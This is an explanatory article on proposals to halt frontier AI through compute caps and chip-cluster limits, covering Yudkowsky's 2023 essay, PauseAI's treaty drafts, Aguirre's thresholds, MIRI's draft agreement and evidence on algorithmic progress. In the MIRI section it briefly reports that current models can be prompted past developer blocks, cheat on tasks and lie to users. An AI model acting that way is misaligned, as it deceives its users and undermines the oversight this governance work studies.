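# Compute caps and GPU cluster limits as proposals to halt frontier AI

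## What a compute cap is, and the first calls for one

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most proponents believe that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that governments should therefore stop companies from building it. They want to restrict computing power because the most capable models need enormous amounts of it. Many would also add a cluster limit, which caps how many AI chips anyone may hold or network together without monitoring. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to a general audience in a March 2023 magazine essay. Campaigners and researchers have since drafted treaties with numerical limits.

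### How computing power goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets these parameters. The computer feeds in a piece of text, measures how wrong the prediction was, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers call this first stage pre-training. Shorter rounds of post-training then train the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or an action.

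Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a 6 with 24 zeros after it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023 that the early proposals used as their reference point, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

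FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips works, not the total work a training run takes. Nvidia's H100, which policy writers use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. One H100 at full speed would need some 640 years to repeat GPT-4's training. Ten thousand would need a little over three weeks, though real runs take longer because the chips work well below full speed. Developers therefore build clusters of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, connected by links fast enough for all of them to update one shared model.

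That physical bulk attracts people who want to stop AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes the case in Chapter 8 of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and changes in an instant, and that none of this is true of hardware. He likens large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

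AI chips depend on a few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The chips can also be counted, at least roughly. The paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Training methods and datasets can't be counted this way, because a better method fits in a short paper or in one researcher's head, and copying a dataset leaves no trace.

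Advocates of compute caps admit that compute is only a proxy for danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call it pragmatic but indirect. They prefer it to testing models for dangerous abilities because tests miss failures that nobody thought to look for. A limit on compute also lets governments step in before a model with uncontrollable abilities exists. The main technical dispute about caps is whether compute will remain a useful proxy as training methods improve.

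### A ceiling on the total and a limit on the cluster

A compute cap applies to the total FLOP of a training run, while a cluster limit applies to chips held together, whatever they are computing. The difference matters because a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs long enough. Sixteen H100s, which fit in one or two server cabinets, would reach 10^24 FLOP after about two years at full speed.

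Total training compute is closer to what the advocates fear than the number of chips, since a model's abilities depend on how much training it has had. But it is harder to verify than the chips in a room, because an inspector has to know what the chips did, for how long, and whether two declared runs were really one. The cluster limit makes the cap enforceable because inspectors can concentrate on monitored sites if nobody elsewhere holds enough chips to reach the cap in a reasonable time. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on this principle, that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must come under control. Aguirre would build part of the limit into the hardware by giving each chip a list of the only other chips it can connect to.

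Laws have used FLOP thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to forbid training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite both as precedents for counting FLOP. Some treaty proposals work in a similar way. Under the one in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), crossing a compute threshold would bring oversight rather than a ban. Yudkowsky and his successors use "cap" to mean a limit that nobody may exceed.

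### Yudkowsky's essay

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not specify a compute limit. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories at the time, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 30,000.

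Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of AI since 2001 and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign the letter. He gave his reasons in a TIME article on 29 March, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

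The letter was concerned with AI that competes with humans, while Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He thinks a lab could cross that line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance which abilities will appear when. By default, he argues, such a system would not do what its makers wanted and would not care about people or any other sentient life. Builders could in principle instil such care, but nobody knows how. The system would then use the world's matter, including human bodies, for something else. Confining it to computers would not help for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email.

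He argued that a six-month pause was too short. More than sixty years passed between the first AI research and the abilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing literally everyone, could very reasonably take half as long, or sixty times the length of the pause. He wanted a complete stop because he believed there would be no second try. Engineers usually learn from failure, but a superhuman AI that goes wrong would leave nobody to learn, so the first critical attempt has to succeed. He saw no plan that could make it succeed: OpenAI intended to have some future AI work out how to align AI, and DeepMind had no plan at all. He added that many researchers shared his fear but carried on because they expected others to continue if they quit. He treats this as a collective action problem that the rest of humanity has to solve for the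 industry.

The premise that death is the default outcome bears most of the load. Yudkowsky mainly asserts it here, and his analogies (a ten-year-old playing a top chess program, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first) illustrate who would win a conflict, not why one would arise. A reader who thinks catastrophe possible but unlikely could accept the argument about second tries and still want something much weaker than what he asks for, which is this:

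- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He might exempt AIs that learn only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and short of the point where they talk or plan, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.
- The closure of all large GPU clusters.
- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would move down over the years to offset more efficient algorithms.
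- Immediate multinational agreements, so that the work does not simply move abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold.
- Force as a last resort. If a country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky's essay includes both kinds of limit but gives no numbers. He does not define a "large" cluster, set the first ceiling, or describe an inspectorate or a test for when training might resume. He states how much he thinks survival would require and leaves the drafting of rules to others.

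Most of the public reaction concerned nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wrote that diplomacy should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a harsh but not baseless paraphrase of that ranking. The article went further and reported that he wanted the world to threaten countries with nuclear attack if they would not stop their research, which is not in the TIME text. Business Insider led with the milder "shut it all down".

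Yudkowsky answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March. He meant a conventional strike on a data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He wrote that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

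### PauseAI's proposal

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives the group's aim as a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group's fear is similar to Yudkowsky's, but its programme is more conventional, relying on a treaty and an inspectorate rather than airstrikes.

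In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would create an agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This agency would approve the deployment of models, and also any new training run above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggested one billion parameters. General AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 would face a ban unless someone could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

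- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 FLOP in training;
- expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. PauseAI listed GPU tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, financial intelligence and incentives for whistleblowers as ways to catch violations.

These tests are stricter than the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" suggests. The FLOP limit is about half of what outside estimates give for GPT-4, so repeating GPT-4's training would break the rule. A model with one billion parameters is small by recent standards and can run on a phone, so the agency would have a great many applications to read. The exemption for systems with guaranteed safety is narrow too. PauseAI warns that evaluations alone are not enough and that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which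 case the ban would be permanent. The agency could still approve some research. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* gives the need to learn about safety from real models as one reason for allowing certain training runs.

PauseAI does not expect a fixed FLOP cap to be enough forever. It says that training a potentially superintelligent model could eventually cost only a few thousand dollars, or perhaps even be possible on consumer hardware, and it suggests two measures to prepare. Governments would limit the publication of more efficient training algorithms and improvements in running models, using methods similar to those they use against illegal pornography. They would also limit progress in hardware, including lithography, chip design and new approaches such as photonic and quantum computing. These measures would affect academic publishing and the whole semiconductor industry as well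 as AI companies.

PauseAI has revised the text at least twice since. On 4 February 2025 PauseAI (2025) replaced the opening demand, a pause on systems beyond GPT-4, with a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the parameter and FLOP tests, but instead of a comparison with GPT-4 it used an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI had reported about the same score for GPT-4, so the threshold hardly changed, but a regulator could now measure it. The larger change was to the diplomatic process. After three AI summits had produced nothing binding, PauseAI now wanted a faster process that included both the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

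In a version dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) names the international agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and adds a veto for signatories. A large enough coalition of opposing countries could block the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it were safe, and could object to the values or instructions its builders gave it. The limits on publication and hardware remain. PauseAI now defends the publication limits by pointing to biosecurity, where it thinks restrictions on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well.

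Meindertsma also co-wrote the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2025 and tries to work out the mechanisms that the campaign's proposal mostly just lists. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine three kinds of control. The first would be built into the chips: a tamper-proof limit on the operations they perform, a licence they need in order to keep working, or a fixed set of chips that can communicate only with each other. The second would use registries to track each chip from factory to owner and require sellers to verify their customers' identities. The third would use export controls and production quotas to limit how many chips reach the market.

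The paper compares the sequence to income tax. Lawmakers define what is taxable, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors check afterwards. A pause would likewise need a defined threshold, hardware or licences that block a forbidden run before it starts, and audits to find any runs that were not blocked. The paper suggests an expert panel to keep the threshold current, revising it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. It acknowledges that the hardware controls in particular are not all ready for use, and it does not assume that the political will exists.

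### The numbers side by side

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a cap as treaty articles in 2023. Their draft has a Moratorium Threshold, above which states would prohibit both civilian and military AI systems, and a lower Danger Threshold, above which developers would have to demonstrate safeguards. States would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. An international agency could lift that threshold if there were compelling evidence that the agency could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

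Aguirre's version would permit far more. He distinguishes what governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that institutions can manage. Keep The Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast even a permitted model could run inference. His figures in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who collected the thresholds of several proposals.

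The last row is MIRI's draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the FLOP thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the cluster limit in H100-equivalents and notes that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, safeguards or monitoring above | Limit on speed or on chips held together |
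|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No figure; states declare large concentrations of hardware |
| PauseAI, February 2025 version | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or an expected 86% on MMLU, unless safety can be guaranteed | About 10^9 parameters | No figure |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; licence above 10^18 FLOP/s |
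| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and GPT-4's training compute falls between the lowest and the highest. Training GPT-4 again would take about twenty times the compute allowed by the Miotti and Wasil treaty or MIRI's draft. Aguirre's cap would let a licensed developer use fifty times as much compute as GPT-4 took. The proposed limits on computing speed differ even more. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Evidently, people who agree that superintelligence must not be built yet still disagree about how close existing models are to it, or about how large a safety margin to keep.

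Individual authors have also changed the limits they propose. Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and co-authors published in 2025, as proposing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 treaty. They also list the Pause Button paper as proposing a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that number only as an example, drawn from regulatory proposals, of a threshold that would trigger closer scrutiny.

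Two compute caps with the same number can set different limits, because proposals define a FLOP differently. Miotti and Wasil define it as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while Aguirre counts operations on 16-bit ones. A chip's speed can differ by a factor of ten depending on the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the chip, so a treaty that didn't specify the precision would leave its cap uncertain by about as much.

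## MIRI's draft agreement to stop large training runs

The most detailed plan for a compute-based halt comes from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary that explains the numbers and cites older treaties for most of the mechanisms. The agreement would stop the training of more capable general AI until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and his colleagues think that could take decades.

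### Why the limit is so low

Their argument starts with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Nobody can write a goal into a model's parameters by hand, and developers already fail at easier versions of the problem. Users can still prompt models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. The authors expect the harder problems to appear only at the stage where, as Yudkowsky argued, developers would get no second try.

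Unlike the TIME essay's argument, the report's does not depend on death being the default outcome. The report argues that even a 10% chance of extinction, which it says many experts consider about right, is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear plants. That makes the case easier to accept, but justifying a halt also requires showing that milder measures would fail. The report argues that a licensing authority would know no more than the companies about how to align an advanced AI. It also casts doubt on having early human-level AIs do the alignment research, because those AIs would already have to be trustworthy or at least controllable.

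They would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) compared continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Stopping early also makes the rules simpler. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

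The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Its authors did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

### What developers could still train

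Under the draft, developers would count the operations they perform or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so they could not lower the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. It would cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP and count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. MIRI estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are openly available to download, and no treaty could recall the copies, but governments could still try to stop people from making them much more capable. The limit applies to each run separately, which leaves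 a gap because the draft has no rule for adding up several smaller runs on the same model. Inspectors would have to notice the pattern when developers asked for approval.

Any training run between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer's government would first report the run to the agreement's technical body and provide the training code, an estimate of the FLOP, and supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

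During a training run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also test finished models, partly to find out whether a given amount of compute now produced more capable AI than before. If so, it could propose lower thresholds.

Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The technical body could also grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judged safe. Existing AI services could keep running. But a company would need approval from American and Chinese officials on site to train a new mid-sized general-purpose language model.

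### The sixteen-chip limit

Governments would have to put every covered chip cluster into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s and either sit in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much computing power. MIRI's summary compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab.

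The limit of 16 follows from the limits on FLOP. MIRI assumes 8-bit training, which doubles an H100's 16-bit speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it again, so each chip counts at its 16-bit speed:

- 16 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 FLOP at that speed takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or two years

The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes. Its last column gives the time by which MIRI expects governments to have registered clusters of each size.

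| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

The last two columns nearly match, so if someone started a forbidden run on the day the agreement took effect, the authorities would find the cluster at about the time the run reached 10^24 FLOP. The schedule protects the post-training limit much less well. Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could use 10^23 FLOP to post-train an existing open model in 73 days, and could do this five times a year.

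The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all covered clusters. MIRI's appendix allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 chips. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and that it chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. It adds that the technical body might still have to reduce the limit to eight.

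Under consolidation, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would submit a register of the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, the government would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction.

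Inspectors would monitor new chips from the production of memory and logic chips through packaging to installation in a declared facility. A plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making machines would need the governing council's consent even between members, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave. The council could also limit total annual production to prevent stockpiling.

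Inspectors then have to establish what the declared chips are doing. One method is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Groups training one model together have to exchange parameter updates constantly, while groups running a finished model have little to send each other, so slow connections would make a large training run very inefficient but leave inference mostly unaffected. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. Scher described this research as early-stage and said that better methods of distributed training might make the bandwidth limit less effective. A facility would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

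### The ban on some research

A cap on compute would not stop capabilities from rising through better methods, so the draft restricts research too. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

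The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which it would monitor, and a banned one. Member states would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside former AI labs. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and said that counting people would work only while humans did most of the research.

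### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would run inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the rules. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Technical Body's Director-General could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the scope of the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either government could end it by withholding consent.

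The veto would also let Washington or Beijing block inspections on its own territory. A member that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Council approved it unanimously, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. MIRI relies on the two governments to watch each other with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would give both of them all the information it had. Each side would have a good chance of detecting a violation by the other, but no neutral body could rule on it.

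Members would first respond to violators and countries outside the agreement with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them by military force. The draft thus turns Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal into a treaty provision with conditions. A state using force would have to publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable their covered clusters and chip-making equipment.

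### The earlier draft and the book's eight chips

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website has an earlier version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same FLOP thresholds and 16-chip limit but different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency, open to all states, would answer to a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order an inspection, and no member could veto it.

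The earlier version was also easier on developers. Article IV required them to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but a run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless it had asked for more time. The earlier version did not list permitted techniques. The agency would also have kept information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the November draft passes all of it to the two governments. The commentary to the earlier draft mentioned a two-power agreement as an alternative in which each side would give up less autonomy. MIRI's later choice of a two-power agreement probably makes it easier for the United States and China to accept, but gives every other country less say in rules that would bind it.

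The book suggests a lower limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, and Scher's talk in August 2025 used eight H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this limit in an online answer, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They argue that it is better to set the limit too low and hamper a few people's interesting projects than to set it too high and kill everyone. They note that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000.

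This asymmetry is a good reason to err on the low side, but it doesn't justify any particular number, since the same reasoning would support a limit of four chips, or one. MIRI's commentary gives a better defence of its limit of sixteen. Sixteen chips would take impractically long to reach the banned amount of training compute, hardly any private person owns that many, and inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters.

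### The arms-control precedents

MIRI's main precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because explosive yield was part of what made the weapons dangerous, while a FLOP count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. MIRI's draft is less strict in one respect, because it would leave existing models and chips in use.

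MIRI draws its inspection rules from START, which involved hundreds of site visits in its first few years, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the challenge inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides the basic bargain, in which countries may use a dangerous technology peacefully if they accept monitoring. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for the research ban. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

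The report says that precedents show such mechanisms are feasible, but not that this agreement would work. Some of its examples ended badly. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations.

Scher lists further differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. Most people already regarded nuclear and chemical weapons as dangerous, but they do not yet agree about AI. More money is also at stake. He puts the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion, and the value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to support his point. A nuclear arsenal gives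 its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner as well. This last difference favours an AI treaty, but only if governments believe the danger is real.

### How a halt would begin and end

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the agreement soon. Its paper sketches a hypothetical, gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both would start tracking chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before adopting the full agreement.

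This is hard to reconcile with the argument for stopping early. During each year of confidence-building, chips spread, models improve, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. The website draft advises against taking smaller steps first for a similar reason. The newer report accepts the delay on the grounds that there is no political will for anything faster. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a different sequence, starting with a temporary slowdown to gain time for a more durable regime. It names MIRI's agreement, which it labels "Plan S", as one candidate for that regime.

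The agreement has no end date. The report suggests these conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong alignment field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a number or a test, and they appear in the report's discussion rather than in the treaty articles. In practice the halt would end when the United States and China both agreed to end it, and either could prolong it indefinitely. According to the report, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The report also acknowledges that leaders could one day have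 to either let a secret project reach superintelligence first or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

MIRI's report concedes that the agreement would have several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The report does not estimate the size of any of these harms, but it argues that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

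MIRI also rejected a stricter version, in which governments would destroy AI chips and dismantle the supply chain. A country that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. With the chips intact, it could move quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. MIRI accepted that risk so that people could keep using existing AI.

MIRI's position has hardly changed since. Its May 2026 summary keeps the same thresholds but says the Council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China. In the original, MIRI expected it to grow. The conference version, which MIRI published in July 2026, repeats the judgement that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". That version still uses evidence on model capabilities from 2025, and it warns that better methods could make the limits inadequate.

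## Would a limit on compute hold capabilities in place?

For over a decade, better methods and data have let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, and a compute cap does not prevent this. Critics therefore say that any fixed cap becomes less effective over time, because a model that would have exceeded it one year can be matched within it a few years later. MIRI agrees, and its draft restricts research largely for that reason. The dispute is about how fast a cap would lose its effect and whether governments could slow that loss.

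### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. MIRI uses a threefold fall, a figure from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 over the period. The cost of running models has fallen at a similar rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a hard science exam falls about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware.

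A newer estimate is twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It then fitted the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP and b is the quality of its methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

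The estimate depends heavily on k, which could be measured for only three families of models. Using one family gives a fourfold yearly fall and using another gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

The same data allow a rough estimate of what a cap could achieve without limits on research. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. A perfectly enforced cap would therefore have removed a little under half of the growth, if researchers had kept finding better methods just as quickly.

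Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the capability fits under a cap after ln(10^26 ÷ cap) ÷ ln(r) years. The table gives this time for MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP and for 10^22 FLOP, below which anyone could train without permission. Its last row uses the top of the range that Peter Barnett of MIRI estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026).

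| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP | Years until it fits under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The cluster limit would also become less effective over time. MIRI notes that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to get the same assurance. At the threefold rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years. These calculations assume that improvements found on the largest runs work equally well on small ones, which may not be true.

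### Anthropic's training figures

Anthropic, one of the leading labs, confirmed much of the critics' case on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a lab may need a great deal of compute for the experiments that reduce the compute its final training run needs.

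In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the totals included post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of frontier models, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since would cut this by a factor of three, so that matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

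The disclosure most weakens the case for the looser caps. Aguirre's ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model that Kaplan's statement covers, provided the developer had any required licence. MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP, so it would probably still have stopped most of them.

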